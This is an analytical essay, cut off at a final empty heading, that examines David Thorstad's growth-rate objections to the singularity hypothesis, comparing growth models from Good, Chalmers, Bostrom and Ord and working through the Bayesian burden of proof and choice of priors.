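# Growth-rate objections to the singularity hypothesis and the burden of proof

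## The singularity hypothesis and the objection to its growth claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can improve AI, machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, until it far exceeds the human level and the course of history changes. This growth would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Writers on the subject call the period of rapid growth an intelligence explosion.

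Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces the term "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the term, and people came to use it for different things. Eden compared the careful accounts and found three elements in all of them: superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. The objection discussed here is to the claim of acceleration.

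### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

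Good's argument doesn't specify a growth rate. Its premises are compatible with a machine designing a successor that is twice as good or only very slightly better, and with the work taking a week or ten years.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument in explicit steps, from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought each step after human-level AI would take decades at most, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision interfered.

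Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, took up the question of speed in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), treating the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system further. Bostrom expected the effort to rise steeply after a "crossover" point at which the AI itself does much of the work, and the difficulty probably to fall. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, Bostrom concluded that a fast or medium takeoff looked likely, though a slow one remained possible. (The person who wrote the summary called this one of the book's most controversial arguments, and did not think it held.)

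### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad developed a systematic objection to the hypothesis's growth claims in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. It argued that the hypothesis "rests on implausible growth assumptions". *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version online in May 2024 and included it in a 2025 issue. The published version (2024) replaces "implausible" with "undersupported", a slightly different charge, since an assumption can lack support and still be true. Thorstad did not retreat far, though, because both versions say that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, and the published one adds only that others may disagree.

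Thorstad concedes a good deal at the outset. Earlier critics had mostly said either that "general intelligence" is too confused an idea to support the argument, or that machines will not reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad grants both points to the defenders for the sake of argument: general intelligence is a coherent notion, and the general intelligence of machines may come meaningfully close to ours. Thorstad gave a reason for the first concession in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. A defender who gives up the word "intelligence" can substitute a bundle of reasoning tests and benchmarks, and claim that scores on those will rise at an accelerating rate to well beyond the human level. Replying that this isn't really intelligence would reassure nobody. (Thorstad credits the point to Chalmers.)

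A consequence of these concessions is that the arrival of roughly human-level AI would not refute the objection, because Thorstad has already allowed for it. The dispute is about what happens afterwards, and how fast. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting the growth claims:

1. Sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
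2. Good ideas get harder to find as research goes on, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.
3. A single bottleneck, meaning a part of the process that does not speed up, is enough to slow the whole.
4. Physical constraints, from finite resources to the laws of nature, will close off many of the routes to further growth.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it, such as memory and processing speed, so explosive growth in intelligence would need even more explosive growth in those.

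The demand for extraordinary evidence sets a standard of proof. The other four reasons are claims about how research and computing work, and evidence can count for or against them. Thorstad uses the reasons to argue that defenders of an intelligence explosion need a strong argument, which he thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has supplied. He does not say that the reasons together make an intelligence explosion physically impossible.

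### What kind of growth

Whether growth is "accelerating" depends on how one measures it. Suppose a system's intelligence goes from 1 unit to 2 and then to 3. Its absolute growth is steady at one unit per step, but its relative growth (the percentage change) falls from 100% to 50%. If its intelligence instead goes from 1 to 2 and then to 4, its absolute growth doubles from one unit to two, while its relative growth stays at 100%. Thorstad points out that people who speak of growth rates usually mean the relative kind, and "accelerating growth" here means growth whose percentage rate rises over time.

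Four types of growth come up repeatedly in this debate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a compact way to write three of them. Let $A$ stand for the capability of an AI system, and let its rate of increase depend on the level it has already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $k$ is a positive constant, and the exponent $r$ fixes the type of growth.

When $r = 0$, growth is linear. The system gains the same amount in every period, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

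When $r = 1$, growth is exponential. The gain is proportional to the level, so the percentage growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time.

When $r$ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate rises with the level reached, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual interpretation is that the model must stop applying before that date.

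Logistic growth needs an extra term for crowding or some other limit:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

While $A$ is small, the extra term has little effect and the curve looks exponential. As $A$ approaches the ceiling $K$, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero and the curve levels off, forming an S shape.

The table gives a worked example of each, with the constants chosen so that all four start at 1 and reach 2 after one year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

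| Type of growth | Start | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | formula reaches infinity | no value |
| Logistic | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | just under 10 |

No one could tell from the first two columns alone which curve the system was on. Even after 18 months, the exponential and logistic figures are so close that a small measurement error could hide the difference. Nearly all of the hyperbolic curve's growth comes at the end, and the curve passes 1,000 less than a day before the two-year mark.

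Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. Each increase is larger than the last (1, 2, 4, 8), but the percentage growth rate stays the same. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years, it would take 20. Neither looks much like an explosion, so most authors, according to Thorstad, have had something faster in mind, most commonly hyperbolic growth.

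These figures depend on the doubling time as well as on the type of curve. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. If each doubling took three months, exponential growth would produce that rise in two and a half years, with no increase in the relative growth rate. Very fast improvement in AI therefore does not by itself show that the relative growth rate is rising, and growth could be only exponential and still be fast.

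### Earlier doubts about growth

Others had pressed this kind of objection before Thorstad. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2008 that processing power is not a "pixie dust" that solves every problem. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge each further step requires. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh 2016) cites both and adds several arguments from within AI research. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, expected machines to become more intelligent than humans within 30 or 40 years, but doubted the runaway growth that is supposed to follow.

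One of Walsh's arguments is that, because of diminishing returns, an AI system could improve itself forever and still not get very far. If each round of improvement brings only half the gain of the round before, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. This assumes a first gain of one half, which takes the system from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and so on towards 2. A larger first gain would raise the limit but not remove it. Chalmers had seen the same problem in 2010, and imagined a 10% improvement that leads to one of 5%, then one of 2.5%. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21%.

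The example shows that self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, but it does not show that gains will halve. Shrinking gains also do not necessarily imply a ceiling. If the gains are instead one half, one third, one quarter and so on, each is smaller than the last, but a system that starts at 1 passes 2 in the third round. Ord points out that a series of this kind eventually exceeds any finite level. Growth is slow, however, and reaching 10 takes more than twelve thousand rounds. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink and how long each round takes, and neither can be settled by reasoning alone.

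Another of Walsh's arguments is weaker now than it was in 2016, when he observed that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had not improved itself and that people had devised every improvement to its algorithms. Ord's counterexamples include AI systems that have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. The loop that Good described now partly exists, with people still in it.

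That makes the growth question more pressing but doesn't answer it. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) replied to the sceptics with evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth should occur. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey of recursive self-improvement, still treats the question as open because gains over a few generations of AI systems do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration.

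The relevant evidence comes from long-run economic history, growth models, physical limits, records of research productivity, measurements of AI performance, studies of bottlenecks and reports from inside AI laboratories. A weakness in one kind of evidence need not affect the others, so it is best to consider each separately, after establishing how much growth the hypothesis requires and who has the burden of proof.

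## What growth the hypothesis claims

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis hold different versions of it. Some have written down equations, while others expect only that machine intelligence will rise a long way in a short time. The version that Thorstad attacks has three parts, a division he takes from earlier work by Eden and colleagues: a quantity, a period of accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in history. The quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. After the discontinuity, what happens to people depends mainly on their dealings with AI systems.

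Thorstad argues that growth must last to produce the discontinuity. Many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. His example is world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century and which forecasters now expect to level off. A similar burst in machine intelligence could be impressive without changing the course of history much. Defenders of the hypothesis must therefore show that rapid growth will continue through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which is much harder than showing that it is happening now.

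One could dispute this inference by arguing that passing the human level is itself what changes history, because people are then no longer the most intelligent agents. In that case, the acceleration might not have to last long afterwards. The demand for many orders of magnitude of growth therefore has to rest on what defenders have said about the size of the rise.

### How large a rise

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2012) sets a minimum target of 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. A commentary published with the chapter called a hundredfold rise in a short time "quite a stretch" and criticized the chapter for not defining how short that time was.

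Chalmers describes a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison is more vivid but harder to turn into a number. Suppose a test gave a mouse 1 point and the cleverest human 100. The machine would score 199 if "as far beyond" means an equal difference, or 10,000 if it means an equal ratio. Nobody has such a test, so the comparison implies a very large gap but doesn't determine how many doublings would close it.

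Bostrom calls the transition to superintelligence the "takeoff". It begins when a machine roughly matches one human adult in intellectual capability, and is complete when the machine is vastly beyond the combined capability of all humanity. A thousand people would fall far short of that level, though it is unclear how a thousandfold rise in one system's intelligence compares with a thousand people.

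A hundredfold or even a thousandfold rise within two years does not require accelerating growth. Steady doubling every 3.6 months would produce a hundredfold rise in that time, and steady doubling every 2.4 months would produce a thousandfold rise.

### Bostrom's growth model

The best-known equations are those of Bostrom (2014), in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom uses "optimization power" for the design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality, and "recalcitrance" for the system's resistance to improvement. Then

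$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

This doesn't yet predict anything, because it leaves open how the two quantities on the right will change. Bostrom's worked example fills them in.

Before the AI can contribute much to its own design, people supply a constant effort $c$, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce steady doublings only if the work gets easier as the system improves. Specifically, recalcitrance has to fall as $1/I$, where $I$ is the system's intelligence:

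$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{1/I} = cI$$

The system then begins to work on itself, and Bostrom assumes that the effort it supplies equals its intelligence. At the crossover point its effort matches the effort from outside, so the total has doubled. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)I$$

The numbers are easier to see if one measures intelligence in multiples of its level at the crossover, and time in months from that point:

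$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI(1+I), \qquad I(0) = 1, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{18}$$

The solution is

$$I(t) = \frac{2^{t/18}}{2 - 2^{t/18}}$$

At 18 months the denominator reaches zero and the formula goes to infinity. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7. Intelligence has risen a hundredfold after 17.7 months and a thousandfold after 17.97, about 19 hours before the 18-month point. These results agree with Bostrom's figures of 7.5 months for the first doubling, 17.9 for the thousandfold rise and 18 for the singularity.

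Eighteen months is also how long the old trend would have taken to produce a single doubling. The two periods match because the example starts at the point where the AI and the outside world contribute equally. This starting point also makes the example look deceptively mild, since intelligence has not quite quadrupled after the first year or so.

Most of the explosion comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. One can see this by keeping the starting point and the outside effort as they are, and changing only what recalcitrance does after the crossover:

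| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to $I$ | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

In all three cases the AI uses all its intelligence to improve itself. The times to the first doubling differ by only eight months, but the times to a thousandfold increase differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

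Bostrom supports the falling curve by arguing that a doubling every 18 months would roughly match the historical trend of Moore's law (the long-running doubling of hardware capacity) combined with advances in software. Thorstad objects that doubling hardware capacity does not double intelligence, and that the effort behind the hardware doublings grew steeply rather than staying constant. If Thorstad is right, recalcitrance was rising, and the historical trend is no reason to choose the first row of the table.

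It is less clear how much of Bostrom's case depends on this example. He introduces it as an illustration, with the word "suppose", and adds that the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. In his main text, he also gets fast growth without assuming that recalcitrance falls. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and if it is also very low, the doubling time could be "mere seconds" in some scenarios. The speed of growth then depends on the level of recalcitrance around the human baseline, whether or not it keeps falling.

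Bostrom gives several reasons why that level might be low. A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at computer speed, could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A project with human-level software could buy more computers and run more copies. Thorstad finds both developments plausible but thinks they give Bostrom much less support than he needs. The contents of the Library of Congress are already part of humanity's collective knowledge, which "has only taken us so far", and I would add that the gain from reading them comes only once.

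 Gains of this sort raise the growth rate for a time, but they run out unless something else replaces them.

Bostrom's forecast is about how long a takeoff would last. He classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He acknowledges that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent outside myth and religion, but concludes that a takeoff, if it happens, "will likely be explosive".

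### Growth without infinity

Other defenders had separated the hypothesis from literal infinity before Bostrom wrote. Chalmers considers a case in which intelligence goes to infinity because each generation of machines is both cleverer and faster than the last. But he uses "singularity" in what he calls a moderate sense, for an explosion through Good's recursive mechanism "whether or not" it involves divergence to infinity. Chalmers (2010) adds that, given physical limits, the process might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but it could still push speed and intelligence far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time. In a later reply to commentators, he defines a singularity simply as a rapid increase to far greater than human intelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one, without specifying the shape of the curve.

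Some authors include infinity in the definition, partly because nobody then has to agree on how much intelligence is enough. A curve that goes to infinity passes every threshold. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time.

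Ord offers a more modest reading of such curves. A hyperbolic model can be a good one if it fits a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives, even though it later breaks down. Because the curve is so steep near the end, even a brief fit might cover a very large range of capabilities. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. On this reading, showing that intelligence cannot become infinite does little to weaken the hypothesis. A critic would have to show that growth slows before it has gone very far.

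### Narrower claims

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use "weak" and "strong" differently from the 2020 paper. They start from a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Their strong version makes the full growth claim, and their weak version claims less. They argue that the case for the weak version is considerably more forceful, that the objections to it are significantly less compelling, and that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Much of the paper still defends the plausibility of strong growth.

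The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more. It calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios "highly improbable", but says it is credible that recursive self-improvement could, within a short time, change the capabilities of AI models in ways that matter for safety. This is a much weaker claim than that a machine will surpass us by as much as we surpass mice.

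Most recent definitions concern the pace of AI progress. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defines an intelligence explosion as very rapid and accelerating progress that results in "significantly superhuman AI". It suggests that, with computing hardware held fixed, AI systems able to automate all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months. The *Takeoff Forecast*, from the forecasting project AI 2027, describes a software-driven explosion as vast improvement over months to years, mainly from more efficient use of computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as years of advances made in months or less.

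That last kind of definition requires only accelerated growth, meaning a higher rate than before, though it is easy to mistake for a claim about accelerating growth. If three years of progress at the old pace takes three months, progress has become twelve times faster, and the definition is satisfied even if the percentage growth rate then stays constant. A self-sustaining loop is a stronger requirement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the term to a loop strong enough to accelerate AI progress even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers.

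The quantity that is supposed to grow has also changed. Thorstad's target is general intelligence, but many recent models track how efficiently AI software uses computing power, which is easier to measure. Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, because it measures how much research work a stock of computers can do. He thinks it may give a lower bound, since an AI system could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. A share can't exceed 100%, so a system that already performs half the tasks can at most double its capability. The definition of efficiency sets no such limit, so whether an explosion is possible can depend on which quantity is chosen.

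The table sets out the main versions.

| Version | Shape of growth | Size of the rise | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Proportionate gains in each generation; infinity not required | As far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse | Decades at most for each step after human-level AI |
| Loosemore and Goertzel | Explosive | At least 100 to 1,000 times the human level | A "short time" |
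| Bostrom, general claim | Explosive; exponential growth could be enough | From one human to vastly beyond all humanity | Probably minutes to years |
| Bostrom, worked example | Hyperbolic | A thousandfold, then infinity in the formula | 18 months from the crossover |
| Thorstad's target | Sustained exponential or hyperbolic | Orders of magnitude beyond the average human | "Quickly" |
| Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, strong | The full growth claim | Far beyond the human level | A period of rapid progress |
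| Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, weak | Less than the full growth claim | Smaller, but nearly as worrying for safety | A period of rapid progress |
| Forethought | Accelerating, with hardware fixed | Significantly superhuman AI | Possibly months |
| AI 2027 | Vast improvement, mainly from software | Vast, with no single figure | Months to years |
| Chan and colleagues | A dramatic acceleration of progress | Years of advances at the earlier pace | Months or less |
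| *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* | Recursive self-improvement | Enough to matter for safety | A short span of time |

Versions of the hypothesis allow different amounts of time for this growth. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, a characteristic claim of the hypothesis is that AI takes "years or months at the most" to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human. Bostrom's forecast fits that description. Chalmers's argument allows decades for each step, so it could succeed even if the transition were what Bostrom calls slow.

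### Whether the two sides mean the same claim

Defenders could fairly object that, about the shape of growth, Thorstad attacks only the strongest version of the hypothesis. He presents hyperbolic growth as the most common model and uses Bostrom's 18-month example to show how much it assumes. He even suggests that the numbers may be too conservative, because Bostrom also takes seriously a takeoff lasting days or less. But Bostrom's example is an illustration, and Chalmers explicitly does not require infinity. Neither commits to forecasting hyperbolic growth.

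The complaint is wrong about size and speed. Chalmers himself made the comparison with the mouse, and Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Thorstad's target also includes sustained exponential growth, in which the relative growth rate stays constant, so in this respect he attacks a broader claim than his definition suggests. He also sets aside a family of weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

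Thorstad's objections are weaker against a smaller rise, however. He grants that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A small decline becomes a serious problem when it compounds over many rounds. Suppose that the first doubling of some capability takes three months and that each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. Three doublings, an eightfold rise, then take ten months instead of the nine they would take at a constant pace. Ten doublings take four years instead of two and a half, and forty doublings, roughly a trillionfold rise, take 110 years instead of ten.

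The opposite complaint, that defenders have retreated to a weaker claim under criticism, is partly right. They do claim less about size. The recent definitions mostly drop the comparison with mice and the thousandfold rises, and the talk abstract drops the extreme scenarios altogether. But defenders never had to give up infinity, because Chalmers's definition didn't require it. Some also still claim acceleration. Forethought includes it in the definition, and Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the strong version alongside the weak one.

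It is reasonable to defend a narrower claim if the conclusions are also narrower. Evidence that AI could fit several years of progress into a few months would support the claim under the definition that Chan and colleagues use. It would not show that machines will soon be able to upload human minds into computers or make humanity extinct at will, the sorts of outcome Thorstad finds associated with the original hypothesis. Anyone who argues for the weaker version and still expects those outcomes needs a further argument that a smaller rise would be enough to cause them.

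## Why a burden of proof is placed on its defenders

Thorstad's demand for evidence rests on the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In a footnote, Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, which is the probability it deserves before anyone looks at the evidence offered for it. Such a claim needs strong evidence to become credible. Without this definition, a critic could use the slogan against almost anything strange.

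Thorstad thinks defenders owe "many excellent reasons" to believe that AI will in fact sustain very fast growth, and that low confidence is appropriate until they supply them. He thinks it would not be enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that nothing we know rules it out, or that a few suggestive considerations favour it.

### The burden as a probability

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how much evidence this demands. It is simplest in terms of odds:

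$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. A prior of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999, so reaching even odds requires evidence that is about 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. With a prior of 1 in 20, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a ratio of 19 is enough to reach even odds.

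| Prior | Ratio needed for even odds | Probability after a ratio of 10 | Probability after a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 19 | 34% | 84% |

A ratio of 1,000 is high, but several pieces of evidence can reach it together because the ratios of independent pieces multiply. Three such pieces are enough if each is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Three growth models that all make the same assumption about AI researchers are not fully independent, so they count as closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

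Thorstad gives no number for the prior when he makes this argument, although the argument depends heavily on it. Suppose that "a few suggestive considerations" means three independent ones, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Their combined likelihood ratio is 8. That would raise a prior of 1 in 20 to about 30%, but it would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to just under 1%, in which case Thorstad is right that the considerations are not enough.

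The target of even odds is also chosen only for convenience. Someone who ends up giving the hypothesis a 9% probability can agree both with Thorstad, who concludes that nobody should yet place "substantial confidence" in it, and with Chalmers, who thought a singularity worth planning for "if there is even a small chance" of one.

### Where the low prior comes from

Thorstad says his prior is low because the growth rates are unusual, but how low it should be depends mostly on which growth processes he compares them with. Under Laplace's rule of succession, something that has never happened in $n$ comparable cases has a chance of $1/(n+2)$ of happening in the next one. A critic who lists 998 growth processes, none of which kept accelerating, therefore gets a prior of 1 in 1,000, while a critic who lists only 18 gets 1 in 20.

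The longest list contains every growth process, from bacteria in a dish to national economies, and includes Thorstad's example of world population. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that continued hyperbolic growth would make it infinite by 2026, which did not happen. This is a good reason not to extend a curve just because it has fit so far.

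Bacteria and birth rates may not tell us much about machine design. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of long-range technology forecasting, makes a related complaint about sceptics such as Theodore Modis, who has long argued that Kurzweil mistakes S-shaped curves for exponential ones. The complaint is that treating the S-curve as a natural pattern puts a very wide variety of processes into a single class. The sceptic and the forecaster then disagree about which curve to fit, but neither has shown that the processes belong together.

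Examples from technology are less favourable to the sceptic. By Thorstad's figures, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, or about 25 doublings in 50 years. Exponential growth has therefore been sustained through seven orders of magnitude at least once. Thorstad replies that this growth required a steep increase in research effort, and that computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Both points are reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow as transistor counts did. They do not make sustained exponential growth extraordinary in itself, though a percentage growth rate that kept rising for 50 years would be.

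The shortest list contains processes that produce their own researchers. AI belongs on it because a better AI system might design other AI systems. Drug discovery does not, because a better drug doesn't discover other drugs. The other obvious member is humanity itself, since larger populations contained more inventors and some of their inventions fed still larger populations. Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half with no earlier cases and one third with one failure. Neither figure is a serious estimate of the chance that machines will surpass us as we surpass mice. A list this short carries too little information to show that the hypothesis is likely or to justify a prior of 1 in 1,000.

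Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, faced the same difficulty with a different claim. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he asked how good the evidence must be before anyone should believe that AI will soon bring about a "qualitatively different future", perhaps making this the most important century. If human history is half over, it will span between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so the prior that any one of them is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. But if there is a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting galaxy-wide civilization within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important.

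The prior for the same claim varies by a factor of more than 10,000. Karnofsky accepted that he still had a burden of proof, because even a prior of 1 in 1,000 was about a hundred times lower than his own estimate of 15% to 30%.

One could also compare the hypothesis with earlier predictions of the same kind. Chalmers noted in 2010 that Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing his estimate, and neither prediction came true. Karnofsky considered the broader complaint that people have always overhyped AI. He found that expectations were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but that there were not many separate waves of overconfident forecasts. Missed dates are better evidence about the forecasters' timing than about how AI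 would grow once it could improve itself.

### Infinite growth and a thousandfold rise

The prior also depends on how much growth the claim requires. Given the physical limits that Chalmers accepts, the prior for literally infinite growth should be close to zero. A thousandfold rise requires much less growth, so it is at least as probable and could be far more probable.

Suppose, as a simple model, that rapid growth has the same chance of surviving each doubling. If that chance is 50%, the probability that growth survives the ten doublings of a thousandfold rise is about 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 74%, the probability is about 1 in 20. The two priors in the worked example therefore correspond to fairly ordinary opinions about a single doubling.

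With the more generous figure of 74%, a hundredfold rise has a probability of about 14%, and forty doublings have a probability of about 1 in 160,000. For an infinite number of doublings the answer is zero, as it would be for any fixed chance short of certainty. (The model is crude. Whatever carries growth through the first five doublings may well carry it through the sixth, which would make long runs more likely than these figures suggest.)

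Some economists' models of explosive growth have a similar problem because they predict infinite output in finite time. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists this among the objections to such models but still concludes that explosive growth is plausible.

In his Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad said that the "weak" singularity hypothesis is an entirely different claim and needs an entirely different discussion. If so, it also needs a different prior. Showing that growth far beyond the human level would be extraordinary does not justify demanding equally strong evidence for a tenfold rise.

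### Counting falling productivity twice

Thorstad's reasons for doubt may overlap. Growth that keeps accelerating is rare largely because ideas get harder to find, some part of the process fails to speed up, or resources run out. Thorstad himself says that bottlenecks often slow growth, and that physical constraints are one reason rapid growth in nature stops.

Suppose a critic sets the prior probability of an intelligence explosion at 1 in 20 after surveying other technologies, most of which suffered from falling research productivity. The critic then treats the general tendency of research productivity to fall as new evidence that is five times likelier if there will be no explosion. This lowers the odds from 1:19 to 1:95, and the probability to about 1 in 96. But the survey already reflected that tendency, so the probability should have stayed at 1 in 20.

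There are two ways to avoid the mistake. One is to start with a prior that ignores what usually slows growth, and then count each obstacle once. The other is to start with the record of comparable processes, obstacles included, and adjust only for ways in which AI differs from them. The second approach can still use evidence specific to AI. A finding that research productivity is falling unusually fast in machine learning would lower the estimate, and an unusually slow fall would raise it.

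Defenders can make the same mistake in reverse by counting the same evidence twice. If they raise the prior because economic growth accelerated over the long run, they can't cite that acceleration again as evidence for the hypothesis.

### From "implausible" to "undersupported"

The distinction between a prior and the evidence also explains why Thorstad's change of wording between 2022 and 2024 matters. He would have to show that the growth assumptions are improbable to defend the 2022 wording, but he can defend the 2024 wording by examining each argument given for them and showing that it is too weak.

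The easier claim, that the hypothesis rests on undersupported assumptions, also establishes less. If an argument for the hypothesis fails completely, readers should return to the probability they would give the hypothesis without it. A reader who started at 1 in 1,000 should then nearly dismiss the hypothesis, while one who started at one half should stay undecided. Thorstad therefore needs a low prior to justify low confidence. The published paper still relies on one, because its new footnote defines "extraordinary" as "implausible".

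Other revisions soften the criticism in one place and strengthen it in another. The working paper recommended "very low credence" until defenders meet their burden, and the published version recommends "low credence". But Thorstad introduced the earlier paper by calling the case for the hypothesis "surprisingly thin", while the later introduction says that the balance of evidence "tells the other way". The later claim is stronger, because the case for a hypothesis can be thin even when there is no evidence against it.

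### Chalmers and the example of Turing

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in step with intelligence, with the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance.

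Thorstad first objects that this is one observation from one moment. The hypothesis requires proportionality to hold through many rounds of self-improvement, and sceptics never denied that it might have held at some point. The moment was also unusually favourable, because Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries.

Turing's success is about as likely if proportionality lasts as it is if proportionality holds early on and then fades. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the example hardly helps to decide between the two possibilities, whatever the prior.

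Thorstad's second objection is that Chalmers treats intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems as if they were the same. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could avoid this problem by talking about design capacity throughout, but then the Turing example has to show that a small advantage in design capacity produced machines with much more of it. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his advantage was small. His work looks like good evidence that it was large.

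These objections seem right to the extent that Chalmers relies on the example. But he did not claim to have a knockdown argument, and his conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, deliberate prevention and other circumstances that stop intelligent systems from using their capacities. He allows that one could classify resource limits either as defeaters or as a lack of capacity. If a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, his conclusion could still be true even if a shortage prevented any explosion. This makes the conclusion easier to support but less informative about what will happen.

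### Bostrom's reasons for easy improvement

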